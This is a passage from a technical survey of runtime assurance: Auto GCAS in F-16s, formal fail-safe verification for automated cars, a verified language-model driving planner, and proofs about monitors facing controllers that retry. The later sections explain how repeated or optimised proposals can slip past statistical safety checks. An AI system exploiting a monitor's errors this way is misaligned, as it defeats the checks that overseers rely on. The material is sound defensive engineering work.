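Only a conscious pilot could have acted on any of those warnings. The aircraft was also falling at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so waiting three more seconds would have used up nearly all its remaining height.

### Why preventing collisions came third

The developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to Auto GCAS's acceptance, even though preventing collisions is the system's purpose. Pilots can switch it off, and in a psychological study of its introduction, one pilot suggested that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to do so.

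If a larger buffer raised the share of crashes that Auto GCAS prevents from 98 to 99 per cent, but the extra false alarms led slightly more than one pilot in a hundred to switch it off, more pilots would die than before. By contrast, Hobbs and colleagues point out that false alarms are acceptable from a lift door's sensor, because passengers can take the stairs, but the sensor must hardly ever miss a person in the doorway.

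To decide what counts as a nuisance, the developers needed to know when an alert pilot would pull up anyway. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured timing by the "time available", which is how much longer the pilot could have waited before the aircraft would just scrape the ground during recovery. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

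The safety check therefore doesn't need a model of the pilot, although the nuisance criterion includes one. If the pilot hasn't acted by the time the system intervenes, that is evidence that something is wrong.

The price is that all the safety margin has to fit into those 1.5 seconds. For the simplified aircraft at 400 knots, the margin in feet depends strongly on the dive:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the roll and pull-up (feet) | Height lost in 1.5 seconds of diving (feet) |
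|---|---|---|
| 10° | 170 | 180 |
| 30° | 800 | 510 |
| 45° | 1,480 | 720 |
| 60° | 2,250 | 880 |

The last column shows the largest buffer that the nuisance criterion allows over flat ground, which has to cover errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted manoeuvre. In the 45-degree dive, a roll that takes two seconds instead of one uses up 480 of the 720 feet, and a pull of 4 g instead of 5 g uses up 320. The aircraft would survive either fault alone but not both together. In the 10-degree dive, a 200-foot error in the map would be enough to cause a crash. The requirements therefore specify terrain data accurate enough for safe, nuisance-free operation.

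No single buffer suits every flight, so the pilot can choose between two modes. The "norm" mode has buffers adequate for most flying. The "min" mode has smaller buffers to allow deliberate low-level flight, so it gives less protection.

### A narrow check and its limits

Black-Box Simplex must be ready for any sequence of commands from its backup, whereas Auto GCAS has to simulate only one manoeuvre, which engineers have analysed in advance. Auto GCAS also does not need to store the last plan that passed, because its backup always flies the same manoeuvre. The check suits older aircraft with limited computing power, and Hobbs and colleagues add that pilots trusted the manoeuvre because their training had taught them the same one.

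The requirements specify testing the path from the aircraft's present state, whereas the decision module in Black-Box Simplex tests where the next command would lead. The buffer therefore also has to cover whatever the pilot does between checks.

In a narrow valley, a turn might avoid a ridge that the aircraft cannot climb over. A system that can only pull up would have to intervene before the pilot entered such a valley, or risk being unable to help there. This limitation matters less for a fighter with a powerful climb than for a cargo aircraft. Experimental versions for cargo aircraft, small drones and other less agile aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres, and a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft considers nine. A popular rule for such systems is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then fly it. Choosing among several manoeuvres in this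 way gives the pilot more freedom, but each extra manoeuvre needs its own analysis and its own prediction in every cycle.

Black-Box Simplex hands control to the stored plan when a check fails or runs late, whereas Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A wrong recovery can be fatal. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation unit that causes the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A set of hardware and software tests, called System Wide Integrity Management, reduces the risk that any single fault has such an effect. Leaving the pilot in control is a sensible default because most pilots are alert most of the time, but it would be a poor default for a controller that nobody had reason to trust.

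The recovery must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when the angle of attack is too high. These exemptions prevent dangerous or unwanted interventions, but the system cannot protect the aircraft while they apply.

The largest gap is the pilot's authority to switch the system off or interrupt a recovery that has already begun. The safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex holds for any advanced controller because the decision module can always override that controller. No such theorem can hold for Auto GCAS, since a conscious but disoriented pilot could cancel the manoeuvre that would have saved the aircraft. Designers accepted this risk so that pilots would trust the system. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reports that AI agents now fly modified F-16s with a pilot monitoring them. Designers could withhold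 the off switch from agents like these, which do not need to trust the system.

### Saves and losses

The first save in regular service came soon after the system's introduction, on a combat mission in late 2014 (Lockheed Martin, 2015). By 2019 the system had saved eight pilots, according to Lockheed Martin (2019). The company's latest count is 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents, so one of the aircraft must have had two people on board. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the head of Lockheed Martin Israel giving the same figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists one fewer of each, probably because the page is older.

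Both organisations helped to develop the system, and calling an event a save means judging what would have happened without it. There is little doubt in a case like that of the unconscious student, but with a conscious pilot, someone has to judge whether he or she would still have pulled up in time. Investigators can draw on the data that must be recorded at every activation.

Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two deaths that Auto GCAS did not prevent, both in late 2014, when the Air Force had only just begun to retrofit its F-16s. On 6 November, Matthew LaCourse became disoriented while practising an interception and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. On 1 December, William Dubois lost his bearings on a landing approach in the Middle East and hit the ground. Even if Dubois's aircraft had carried Auto GCAS, the exemption for landings might have kept it from saving him.

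Slow installation has left many aircraft unprotected for years. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and then wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster work on the system, as 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports. The US released new flight software in July, and the two countries were still testing it in October. The F-35 received the system in 2019. The US Navy is only now about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

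The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths caused by controlled flight into terrain. These make up three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, so the system could prevent almost three in four pilot deaths overall. The estimate assumes that the system is installed and switched on, so the real share is lower.

### What certification would ask of the monitor

Certification checks whether a system meets the standards for its class. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers, because the main controller then doesn't have to be designed to traditional safety standards that may not fit it. For Auto GCAS, an assessor would instead have to examine the monitor, the backup manoeuvre, the switch between the controllers, the terrain map and the sensors.

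Verification could show that the recovery starts when the predicted path meets the buffered terrain but, as with the ACAS Xu networks, not that this requirement is right. Hobbs and colleagues call checking the requirement "validation". The 1995 pilot study was part of validation, and a proof about the software could not have replaced it.

The more often the main controller heads for a crash, the more reliable the safety layer must be. Let $p$ be the number of times per flight hour that the main controller heads for a crash, and $m$ the share of those cases in which the safety layer fails. The crash rate is then $pm$. Commercial aviation requires developers to show that safety holds for any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", about one in a billion flight hours. If $m = 0.02$, based on the laboratory's 98 per cent, the main controller could head for a crash only once in 20 million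 hours to meet that standard. A fighter does not have to meet it, but the calculation shows why Hobbs and colleagues insist that the main controller must already be somewhat trustworthy.

A controller that headed for a crash once every thousand hours would need a safety layer that failed in at most one case in a million. Flight records cannot establish a failure rate that low. Even if Auto GCAS had succeeded in all of its first 12 emergencies, a failure rate of up to 22 per cent would still be consistent with that record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The evidence has to come mainly from analysis and from tests designed to provoke failures, and both are far more practical for one fixed manoeuvre than for a backup that may output any manoeuvre.

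## Automated driving: checking an arbitrary planner's trajectory against other road users

Auto GCAS checks its recovery path against fixed terrain, but an automated car has to check its plans against other road users, whose future movements are unknown. Within a few seconds, an oncoming car could cross the centre line or a pedestrian could step off the kerb. A check that allowed for everything physically possible would barely let the car drive. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich therefore assume that other road users obey the traffic rules, and check the car's plans against every movement those rules allow.

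### Turning a proposal into a verified trajectory

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, accept proposals from any motion planner, including a neural network. Such planners usually aim for a comfortable ride and consider only the most likely movements of other road users. A verifier then does four things in each planning cycle:

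1. It predicts every place that other road users could legally occupy at each future time.
2. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still brake or swerve to safety.
3. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the predicted places and ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
4. It joins the first part of the proposal to the fail-safe trajectory. The car may drive only this combination.

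If the verifier finds no fail-safe trajectory, the car continues with the last combination that passed verification. Safety follows by the same induction as for the stored plans in Black-Box Simplex, with a parked car as the base case.

The areas other road users are predicted to occupy grow with time, so most proposed trajectories eventually overlap one. Rejecting all of these trajectories would bring the car to a halt. The verifier instead cuts each one off at the last safe moment and lets the car drive the part before the cut. A later cycle can usually extend the trajectory before the car reaches the cut.

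Pek and Althoff rule out machine learning for the backup planner because it has to be fast and open to audit. Their planner solves convex optimisation problems, where any locally best plan is also the best overall. To make the problems convex, it plans the speed first and then the steering. It can therefore miss a manoeuvre that closely links the two, but the car would still have its previous plan.

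### Predicting everything the rules allow

The prediction is a reachable-set computation like the one for the robots, except that the unknown input is another person's driving. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared and may not exceed 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour). After one second, it could be anywhere on a 5-metre stretch of road. After five seconds, that stretch is 58 metres long, because the car could have braked to a stop within 10 metres or driven as far as 68 metres.

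*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) uses traffic rules to shrink these sets. The rules cover driving directions, priority at junctions and the distance that others must keep from the automated car, and the designer can loosen or switch off each one separately. The program computes a region for each simplified model of a road user's motion and takes the overlap of all the regions. Every region contains all permitted movements, so the overlap does too. The regions also cover whole intervals of time, so a collision between two checks cannot go undetected, as it could in the once-per-second analysis of ACAS Xu.

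Each rule the designer assumes other road users will follow makes the predicted region smaller, so the car does less unnecessary braking. But the car's guarantee then depends on people following that rule. If they break it, the region may be too small, and the car may approve a dangerous plan.

Koschi and Althoff aim for legal safety, meaning that the automated car never causes an accident. They consider absolute safety impossible because another driver can always hit the car from behind. Pek and Althoff exclude vehicles behind the car in its own lane from the calculation because the law requires those vehicles to keep their distance. If the verifier had to allow for vehicles following too closely, it could hardly ever approve braking.

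### When to brake and when to swerve

A plan that ends in moving traffic has to leave enough room to the vehicle ahead. The safe distance is the gap that lets the car stop even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,\delta - \frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its maximum deceleration and $\delta$ its reaction time, while $v_b$ and $a_b$ are the speed and deceleration of the vehicle ahead. The formula applies if that vehicle can brake at least as hard as the car. The evasive distance is the gap needed to swerve into the next lane instead:

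$$d_{\text{eva}} = v\,t - s_b(t), \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{2w}{a_{\text{lat}}}} + \delta,$$

where $w$ is the sideways distance to the next lane, $a_{\text{lat}}$ the maximum sideways acceleration and $s_b(t)$ the distance that the vehicle ahead covers while braking for the time $t$.

For their test car, Pek and Althoff set a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a lane width of 3.5 metres and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With these values, a swerve takes 1.24 seconds. At 13.9 metres per second, the car needs 28 metres to stop before a stationary obstacle and 17 metres to swerve around it. Below about 7.5 metres per second, braking takes less distance than swerving.

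The evasive distance accounts only for the time needed to move across, not the time to straighten out. The planner still has to find a drivable path for the whole manoeuvre, and if it can't, the previous plan applies. The planner brakes when braking alone would avoid a collision, since passengers generally prefer that.

### Tests with a BMW and recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series and report that the car stayed safe in all of them. They describe three in detail:

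| Hazard | Last safe moment (s) | Fail-safe manoeuvre | Time for the check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam car standing in the lane | 7 | brakes and stops directly in front of it | 13 |
| Car cuts in from the left and brakes hard | 3.25 | swerves onto the shoulder | 26 |
| Foam pedestrian enters the lane | 6.5 | swerves into the left lane, then stops | 23 |

In the test with the foam car, a malicious planner chose random speeds and steered from side to side without reacting to the obstacle. This is good evidence that the check does not depend on the planner's quality. The other two tests are weaker evidence about real traffic. The car that cut in existed only in the BMW's computer, and the pedestrian's movement was simulated. Pek and Althoff also timed the pedestrian's step into the lane so that the BMW had to swerve and was still able to. The tests show that a real car can compute and follow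 fail-safe trajectories, but not how reliably its sensors would detect such events.

To find out how often the verifier would intervene without need, they recorded four drives on a 17-kilometre route into Munich on a weekday afternoon in March 2019. A human driver played the part of the planner, and the verifier checked the driver's commands afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed:

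| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
| Solver failed although the situation was safe | 14 | no |
| Vehicle drove off the edge of the map into a car park | 7 | no |

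The failures make up 1.6 per cent of the checks, or roughly 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not notice this immediately. That is doubtful, because at the average speed of the drives the car would be braking at about 2 metres per second squared.

The verifier's predictions included oncoming cars turning left across the BMW's path because it had no right-of-way rule requiring them to wait. Adding the rule would remove the resulting interventions, but the car would then rely on oncoming drivers to give way.

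The prediction took 20 milliseconds on average and the fail-safe planning 16, which is fast enough for more than 20 checks per second.

### What remains when a driver cuts in

Suppose the automated car and another car travel side by side at 13.9 metres per second. The other car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the automated car at 4. With the reaction time above, the safe distance is 9.0 metres and the evasive distance is 3.8 metres. The rules forbid the other driver from merging closer than the safe distance, so the prediction treats the space just ahead of the automated car as free. The other driver then cuts in 5 metres ahead and brakes fully.

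The stored plan relied on that space. If the plan was to brake in the lane, the automated car is now four metres short. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the program that computes the predictions, drops an assumption about a road user as soon as they violate it. The predicted region for this driver grows, and the verifier searches for a new fail-safe trajectory. Five metres are enough for the car to swerve to safety if the next lane or the shoulder is free. If neither is, the safety proof no longer rules out a crash.

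The stored plan is still guaranteed to avoid all road users who keep to the rules. Pek and Althoff argue that if a collision happens nonetheless, one can show that another road user broke the rules. That argument requires accurate sensor records and correctly formalised rules. It may settle who is liable, but it doesn't protect a child who runs into the road. A designer can assume less about how pedestrians will behave, but the car will then slow down beside every busy pavement.

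Pek and Althoff criticise a competing model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules, which they may not. Their own assumption that drivers follow the law is open to the same objection. Koschi and Althoff answer that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none. This is convincing as long as nobody mistakes the guarantee for a promise that the car will not crash. Relying on such assumptions also makes the choice of them a public matter, and Pek and Althoff expect authorities to regulate the safety of autonomous vehicles before manufacturers can certify the method for series production.

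### Road users the car cannot see

Koschi and Althoff account for road users that the sensors cannot observe, such as a cyclist behind a parked van. They add phantom road users to the hidden areas and predict their movements as they would for real ones. The car then approaches a blind corner slowly enough to stop if someone appears.

*Don't double it* (2026) points out that such worst-case assumptions can cause deadlocks in dense traffic, and can even create danger by making the car unpredictable to others. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) addresses the excess caution by planning for the likely outcome and using the worst case to ensure a safe fallback. Pek and Althoff do the same for visible road users. But the fallback must still account for every phantom, which limits how fast the car can approach the corner.

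### A language model as the planner

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies the check to a large language model. A program describes the traffic in words, and the model returns three driving actions, such as "accelerate, right lane", in order of preference. The verifier translates each action into a logical formula and computes which states the car could reach while carrying out the action and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users. If no such state is left at some point within the planning horizon, the verifier rejects the action and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

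In one example, a car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second, and the user had asked it to drive faster. The verifier rejected GPT-4o's first two choices, which were both to move to the right lane, because they led to collisions. It accepted the third, which was to slow down and stay in the lane. When Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules to the check, the third choice failed as well. The car was already too close to the vehicle ahead and could restore the required distance only by braking abruptly, which another rule forbids without a reason. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues) claims that a vehicle can fully control its compliance with the rules unless others break them, but this example shows that the vehicle must also start from a state in which compliance is still possible.

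This check slightly overestimates the reachable set, because computing it exactly is generally infeasible. An empty set therefore proves that the action is unsafe, but a nonempty set does not prove that a safe trajectory exists. The guarantee comes from the fail-safe trajectory, which the system computes in parallel.

Lin and colleagues compared their system with DiLu, a language-model driving agent without a formal check, in three simulated motorway settings with 30 runs each:

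| Method | Runs without a collision, by setting (%) | Time steps under fail-safe control (%) | Mean distance, by setting (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93, 53, 77 | none | 117, 95, 102 |
| Check against likely movements | 83, 73, 83 | 7 | 114, 94, 99 |
| Check against all permitted movements | 100, 100, 100 | 4 to 8 | 114, 89, 86 |
| The same, with traffic rules for the car | 100, 100, 100 | 26 to 27 | 86, 70, 72 |

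Checking the trajectory against only the likely movements of other road users did not make the car safe, and in the first setting it did slightly worse than no formal check. Checking against all permitted movements eliminated the collisions and only slightly reduced the distance travelled, but the car often braked abruptly without a reason accepted by the traffic rules. The other vehicles followed a standard driver model, so the collision-free result does not show what happens when people break the rules.

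GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer. In that time, the car at the junction would have travelled 43 metres. A smaller model running locally took 0.67 seconds, and the check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all twelve possible actions without a language model took longer than checking three, but less time than the model took to answer. The verifier could therefore determine which actions are permissible before the model chooses one. Lin and colleagues have tested the system on recorded and simulated traffic and plan to try it on a research vehicle.

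### Safe commands that ruin the mission

A delivery van has 9 kilometres left to drive and enough charge for 12. Its planner commands it to stay in its lane past the exit, and taking the next exit instead would lengthen the remaining trip to 14 kilometres. All the checks above would accept the command because it involves no risk of collision, but the van would not have enough charge to finish its round.

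*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, which came up in connection with the robots' traffic jam, has a monitor for such cases. The monitor predicts the vehicle's physical state $x$ and its mission progress $z$ for the next $H$ steps and accepts a command only if

$$(x_{t+k}, z_{t+k}) \in S_p \cap S_m \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, H.$$

The set $S_p$ contains the states with enough distance to other vehicles and the road edge. The set $S_m$ contains the states from which the vehicle can still complete the mission. If a predicted state falls outside either set, a fallback controller takes over and keeps the vehicle in its lane while slowing it down.

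For the tests, the framework's developers, Tsai and Hariri, inserted faulty commands into a driving simulator. The faults made the vehicle skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted region or waste so much of its budget that it could not finish. Each method faced the same 108 runs:

| Check | Missions completed (%) | Mission faults detected (%) | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 0 | 0 |
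| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Look-ahead, vehicle safety only | 48 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44 | 41 | 30.3 |
| Look-ahead, vehicle safety and mission | 73 | 59 | 5.4 |

The zeros for the vehicle-safety checks are expected, because those checks receive no information about the mission. In the last two rows, the monitor that knew the mission rules but looked only at the present state intervened more than five times as often as the other monitor. It acted too late, so no more missions were completed than with no check. Looking one or two steps ahead was also not enough, with 52 and 54 per cent of missions completed. Looking four steps ahead raised this to 72 per cent, and looking further added almost nothing.

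The result does not depend on a particular planner. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a neural network trained for motorway driving completed 28 per cent of missions on its own and 75 per cent with the monitor. When there were no faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 1 to 11 per cent of feasible commands, with no clear trend as the prediction got longer. There is little data on these false alarms, and the published averages are all consistent with only six runs per setting.

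The fallback took over in all 30 runs that failed under the full monitor, but it did not prevent the failure. In 24 of these runs, the vehicle violated its physical safety limits. The monitor checks the planner's command but not the fallback that replaces it, so slowing down in dense traffic can itself be dangerous. Pek and Althoff's verifier avoids this problem by approving a command only together with a fail-safe trajectory. A mission monitor could likewise store a complete route that still finishes the mission. However, a traffic jam can make that route useless even when everyone obeys the traffic rules, whereas a parked car stays safe as long as others obey them.

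## Controllers that retry: why checking each proposal separately can fail

The language-model planner in the driving tests submitted three actions, and the car carried out the first one that passed the check. Other systems give their controllers many more tries. *DiVeR* (2026), for example, describes robots that sample several candidate movements and carry out the one that a learned network scores highest. Extra tries are safe if the check never passes an unsafe action, but many checks on learned controllers are statistical, so each unsafe proposal has a small chance of passing.

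Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* ("generator" means the controller) that this small chance does not limit the risk once the controller is allowed to retry. The paper is a September preprint labelled draft version 0.5. It contains proofs but no experiments, and nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent test. However, the proofs are short enough to check by hand, and other groups have measured related effects.

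### How the chances add up

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the check passes a given unsafe proposal, so that it stops the proposal with probability $1-\alpha$. If the controller makes $k$ unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the check stops all of them with probability $(1-\alpha)^k$. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 40 per cent after 10 tries and 92 per cent after 50. Any controller that keeps proposing until something passes has this problem, even if it isn't malicious.

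Independence makes a large difference. Suppose a car measures its distance to a wall with a sensor whose error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre. The decision module subtracts 1.64 metres from each reading, so the result exceeds the true distance only 5 per cent of the time. The module admits a command if the car could stop within the reduced distance. A command that needs slightly more room than the car has will therefore pass about 5 per cent of the time.

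If the module takes a new reading for every proposal, the controller can resubmit this command until a lucky reading lets it through. If the module takes one reading per cycle and uses it for every proposal, resubmitting achieves nothing, because the same reading gives the same answer. In the worst case for the designer, the errors never coincide, so each new proposal adds its full 5 per cent:

| Unsafe proposals | Chance that one passes if all share the same error (%) | If errors are independent (%) | If errors never coincide (%) |
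|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 5 | 64 | 100 |
| 50 | 5 | 92 | 100 |

Retries therefore don't always raise the risk, but a designer who knows only $\alpha$ can't rule out the last column.

In practice, repeated checks of the same proposal often make the same mistake. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Asking another judge about the same answer therefore helps little, but a controller that submits a different answer each time still gets a new chance to have a wrong one accepted.

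The figures of 40 and 92 per cent assume that every proposal is unsafe. Usually some are safe, and the controller may submit one of those first. Let $p$ be the share of safe proposals and $\tau$ the chance that a safe one passes. By Iyengar's formula for independent candidates, the share of unsafe actions among those that pass is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-p)}{\tau p + \alpha(1-p)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.9$, this share is 5 per cent if half the proposals are safe, 33 per cent if a tenth are, and 85 per cent if one in a hundred is. Engineers add a safety layer so that the risk won't depend on the quality of the controller, but here it does.

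Programmers face the same problem when they let a language model rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran programs that had passed the usual tests through more thorough ones, and programs from weaker models failed more often. When they included a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing time was free. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds that an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be wrong, because the failures are evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

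### Searching for the highest score

A controller that compares many proposals and takes the one with the highest score can do worse than one that takes the first to pass. If the scores contain errors, the winner is often the most overrated proposal. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) calculates that for $N$ equally good candidates with independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's score exceeds its true value by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. An error that all candidates share does not affect the choice.

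Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested this on simulated robots. At each step, their planner generated 256 noisy variations of a plan and weighted them by a score learned from human preferences. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, which the policy that supplied the original plan did in all 10 runs. With a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, a gentle search still opened the drawer every time, but a harder search failed to open it in all 20 runs. The scorers in the study nevertheless agreed with 75 to 97 per cent of held-out comparisons. Search improved on the original policy when it used the true score.

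These scores measured task success rather than safety, so the experiment doesn't test Wan and colleagues' theorem. But it shows that an ordinary search, not designed to deceive, can find the errors in a learned check. The decline isn't inevitable. *RoboMonkey* (2025) reports that the robot movements selected using one scoring network got worse with more than 8 candidates, while those selected using the developers' own network kept improving up to 64.

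### Certifying a set of actions at once

Wan and colleagues propose that the decision module certify a whole set of actions before it considers what the controller wants. An action counts as safe here if it violates no constraint and leaves the fallback able to take over, much like a recoverable command in Black-Box Simplex. If $\hat{A}$ is the certified set and $A(x)$ the set of actions that are safe in the true state $x$, the error rate that matters is

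$$P\big(\hat{A} \not\subseteq A(x)\big),$$

the chance that the certified set contains any unsafe action. They call a module with a low error rate of this kind "setwise sound".

The car with one reading per cycle already works this way. Its module certifies every command that needs no more than the reduced distance. The set of certified commands can contain an unsafe one only if the reduced distance exceeds the true distance, which happens 5 per cent of the time, so the controller can try a thousand commands without raising the risk. Averaging ten independent readings would reduce the standard deviation to 0.32 metres and the safety margin from 1.64 to 0.52 metres, so the module could admit more commands at the same risk. If the module instead checked each of ten tries against a new reading, the risk would rise to 40 per cent.

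If the number of tries has a known limit, the designer can instead make each check stricter. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of each error, even if the errors are related. So if the check on each of 50 candidates has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of error, the chance of any error is at most 5 per cent.

Stricter checks reject more safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this effect in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball past a block. Their filters check each action using a neural network's compressed summary of the camera images and the ball's motion. To allow for ten tries, the share of unsafe actions that pass must fall from 2 to 0.2 per cent. At that limit, the best of three filters rejected 28 per cent of safe actions instead of 16, and another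 rejected 67 per cent instead of 30. Their method of setting the threshold also needs at least 499 recorded unsafe actions for ten tries and 2,499 for 50.

Even the 2 per cent figure applies only if the controller's unsafe proposals resemble the recorded ones. Mootz and colleagues recorded random actions and left a planner's own proposals for future work. One of their filters passed about 2 per cent of all unsafe actions but 15 per cent of those that were unsafe only because of the block. The filter would therefore be much less effective for a controller that mainly ran into blocks than the overall figure suggests.

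A designer who knows how the controller chooses can do without a sound set. In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) study decisions such as which treatment to give a patient, and predict a range of outcomes for each option. Even if each range is right 95 per cent of the time, the range for the option someone picks may be right less often. They restore the guarantee for one fixed rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. The guarantee depends on that rule, so it wouldn't hold if an opaque controller were replaced.

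### The theorem and its proof

At each step $t$ of a run, the decision module computes a certified set $\hat{A}_t$ from the sensor data. The controller then proposes an action. If the action is in the set, the plant carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The theorem covers every controller, including one with access to the true state, the sensor errors and the certified set.

The first part concerns a single step. It states that the worst controller executes an unsafe proposal with exactly the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action. The proof has two directions:

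- No controller can do worse. The plant carries out only proposals from the certified set, so if it carries out an unsafe one, the set contained an unsafe action.
- Some controller does this badly. Take one that looks at the true state and the certified set and picks an unsafe action from the set whenever there is one. Otherwise it proposes a fixed default action. The default is either in the set, and therefore safe, or outside it, and then the fallback takes over. This controller executes an unsafe proposal exactly when the set contains one.

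A sound set is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a bound that holds for every controller. It is necessary only because the bound must cover even a controller with access to the sensor errors, which no real controller has. A particular controller might be safe enough behind a weaker check, but someone would have to show this for that controller, and again after every update.

The second part covers a run of $T$ steps. Let $\alpha_t$ be an upper limit on the chance that the set at step $t$ contains an unsafe action, whatever the controller and whatever has happened before. Let $\eta$ be the chance that the engineers' advance argument about the plant and the fallback fails. Then

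$$P(\text{violation during the run}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t + \eta.$$

To prove this, consider a run in which the advance argument holds and no certified set contains an unsafe action. Every proposal the plant carries out is then safe. Whenever the fallback takes over, all earlier steps were safe, so the advance argument covers it too. Such a run has no violation, so a violation requires at least one failure, and its probability is at most the sum of the failure probabilities.

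The right-hand side doesn't depend on the controller. Each $\alpha_t$ already allows for the worst history any controller could produce, including one that steers the plant into states where the sensors perform worse. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the controller, even during a run, without changing the bound.

The bound holds in only one direction. An action that is unsafe in the sense defined above does not necessarily lead to a crash, so a system without sound sets may still satisfy every constraint.

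The hardest condition to meet is that the limits $\alpha_t$ hold for every controller. Tests with one controller can't establish this. For example, *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee for a robot that interacts with another agent. The guarantee holds for the situations that arise when that agent follows one fixed policy, and the paper acknowledges that the assumption behind the guarantee may fail if the robot's filtered actions change how the agent behaves.

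### Spending a risk budget over a run

The sum grows with the length of the run. In a 200-step run, like those of the robots crossing the circle, a limit of 5 per cent per step gives a bound of 1,000 per cent, which is useless. To keep the total at 1 per cent, each step could contribute only 0.005 per cent.

Wan and colleagues avoid this by treating all the sensor errors together. The module keeps a region of possible states that, with probability at least $1-\Gamma$, contains the true state at every step of the run. It then certifies only actions that are safe in every state in the region. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that this calculation goes wrong at step $t$, the bound becomes

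$$P(\text{violation during the run}) \le \Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

If the calculation is exact, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero, so with $\Gamma$ at 1 per cent and $\eta$ at 0.1 per cent, the total for the whole run is 1.1 per cent. A check that tests sampled actions statistically would make $\varepsilon_t$ positive and bring back the problem with retries.

The region must contain the whole state at once. If an engineer computed a separate 95 per cent interval for each of the seven robots' 28 state variables, and the errors were independent, all 28 intervals would contain the true values only 24 per cent of the time.

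This approach simplifies the safety layer, but state estimation remains a hard problem. If the sensor errors and disturbances have firm limits, the region follows from those limits and is valid for every controller. Some linear problems have statistical methods that stay valid for a whole run, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a changing hidden state requires further assumptions.

Another filter, described in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), rechecks before each decision which of its certified safety margins still meet the risk limit, and uses the smallest of these. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) tracks its own prediction errors and switches to a safe controller when they become too frequent. According to Mootz and colleagues, adaptive methods of this kind limit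 the long-run average of errors. A run could stay within that limit and still contain a fatal error.

### Why an exact check tolerates retries

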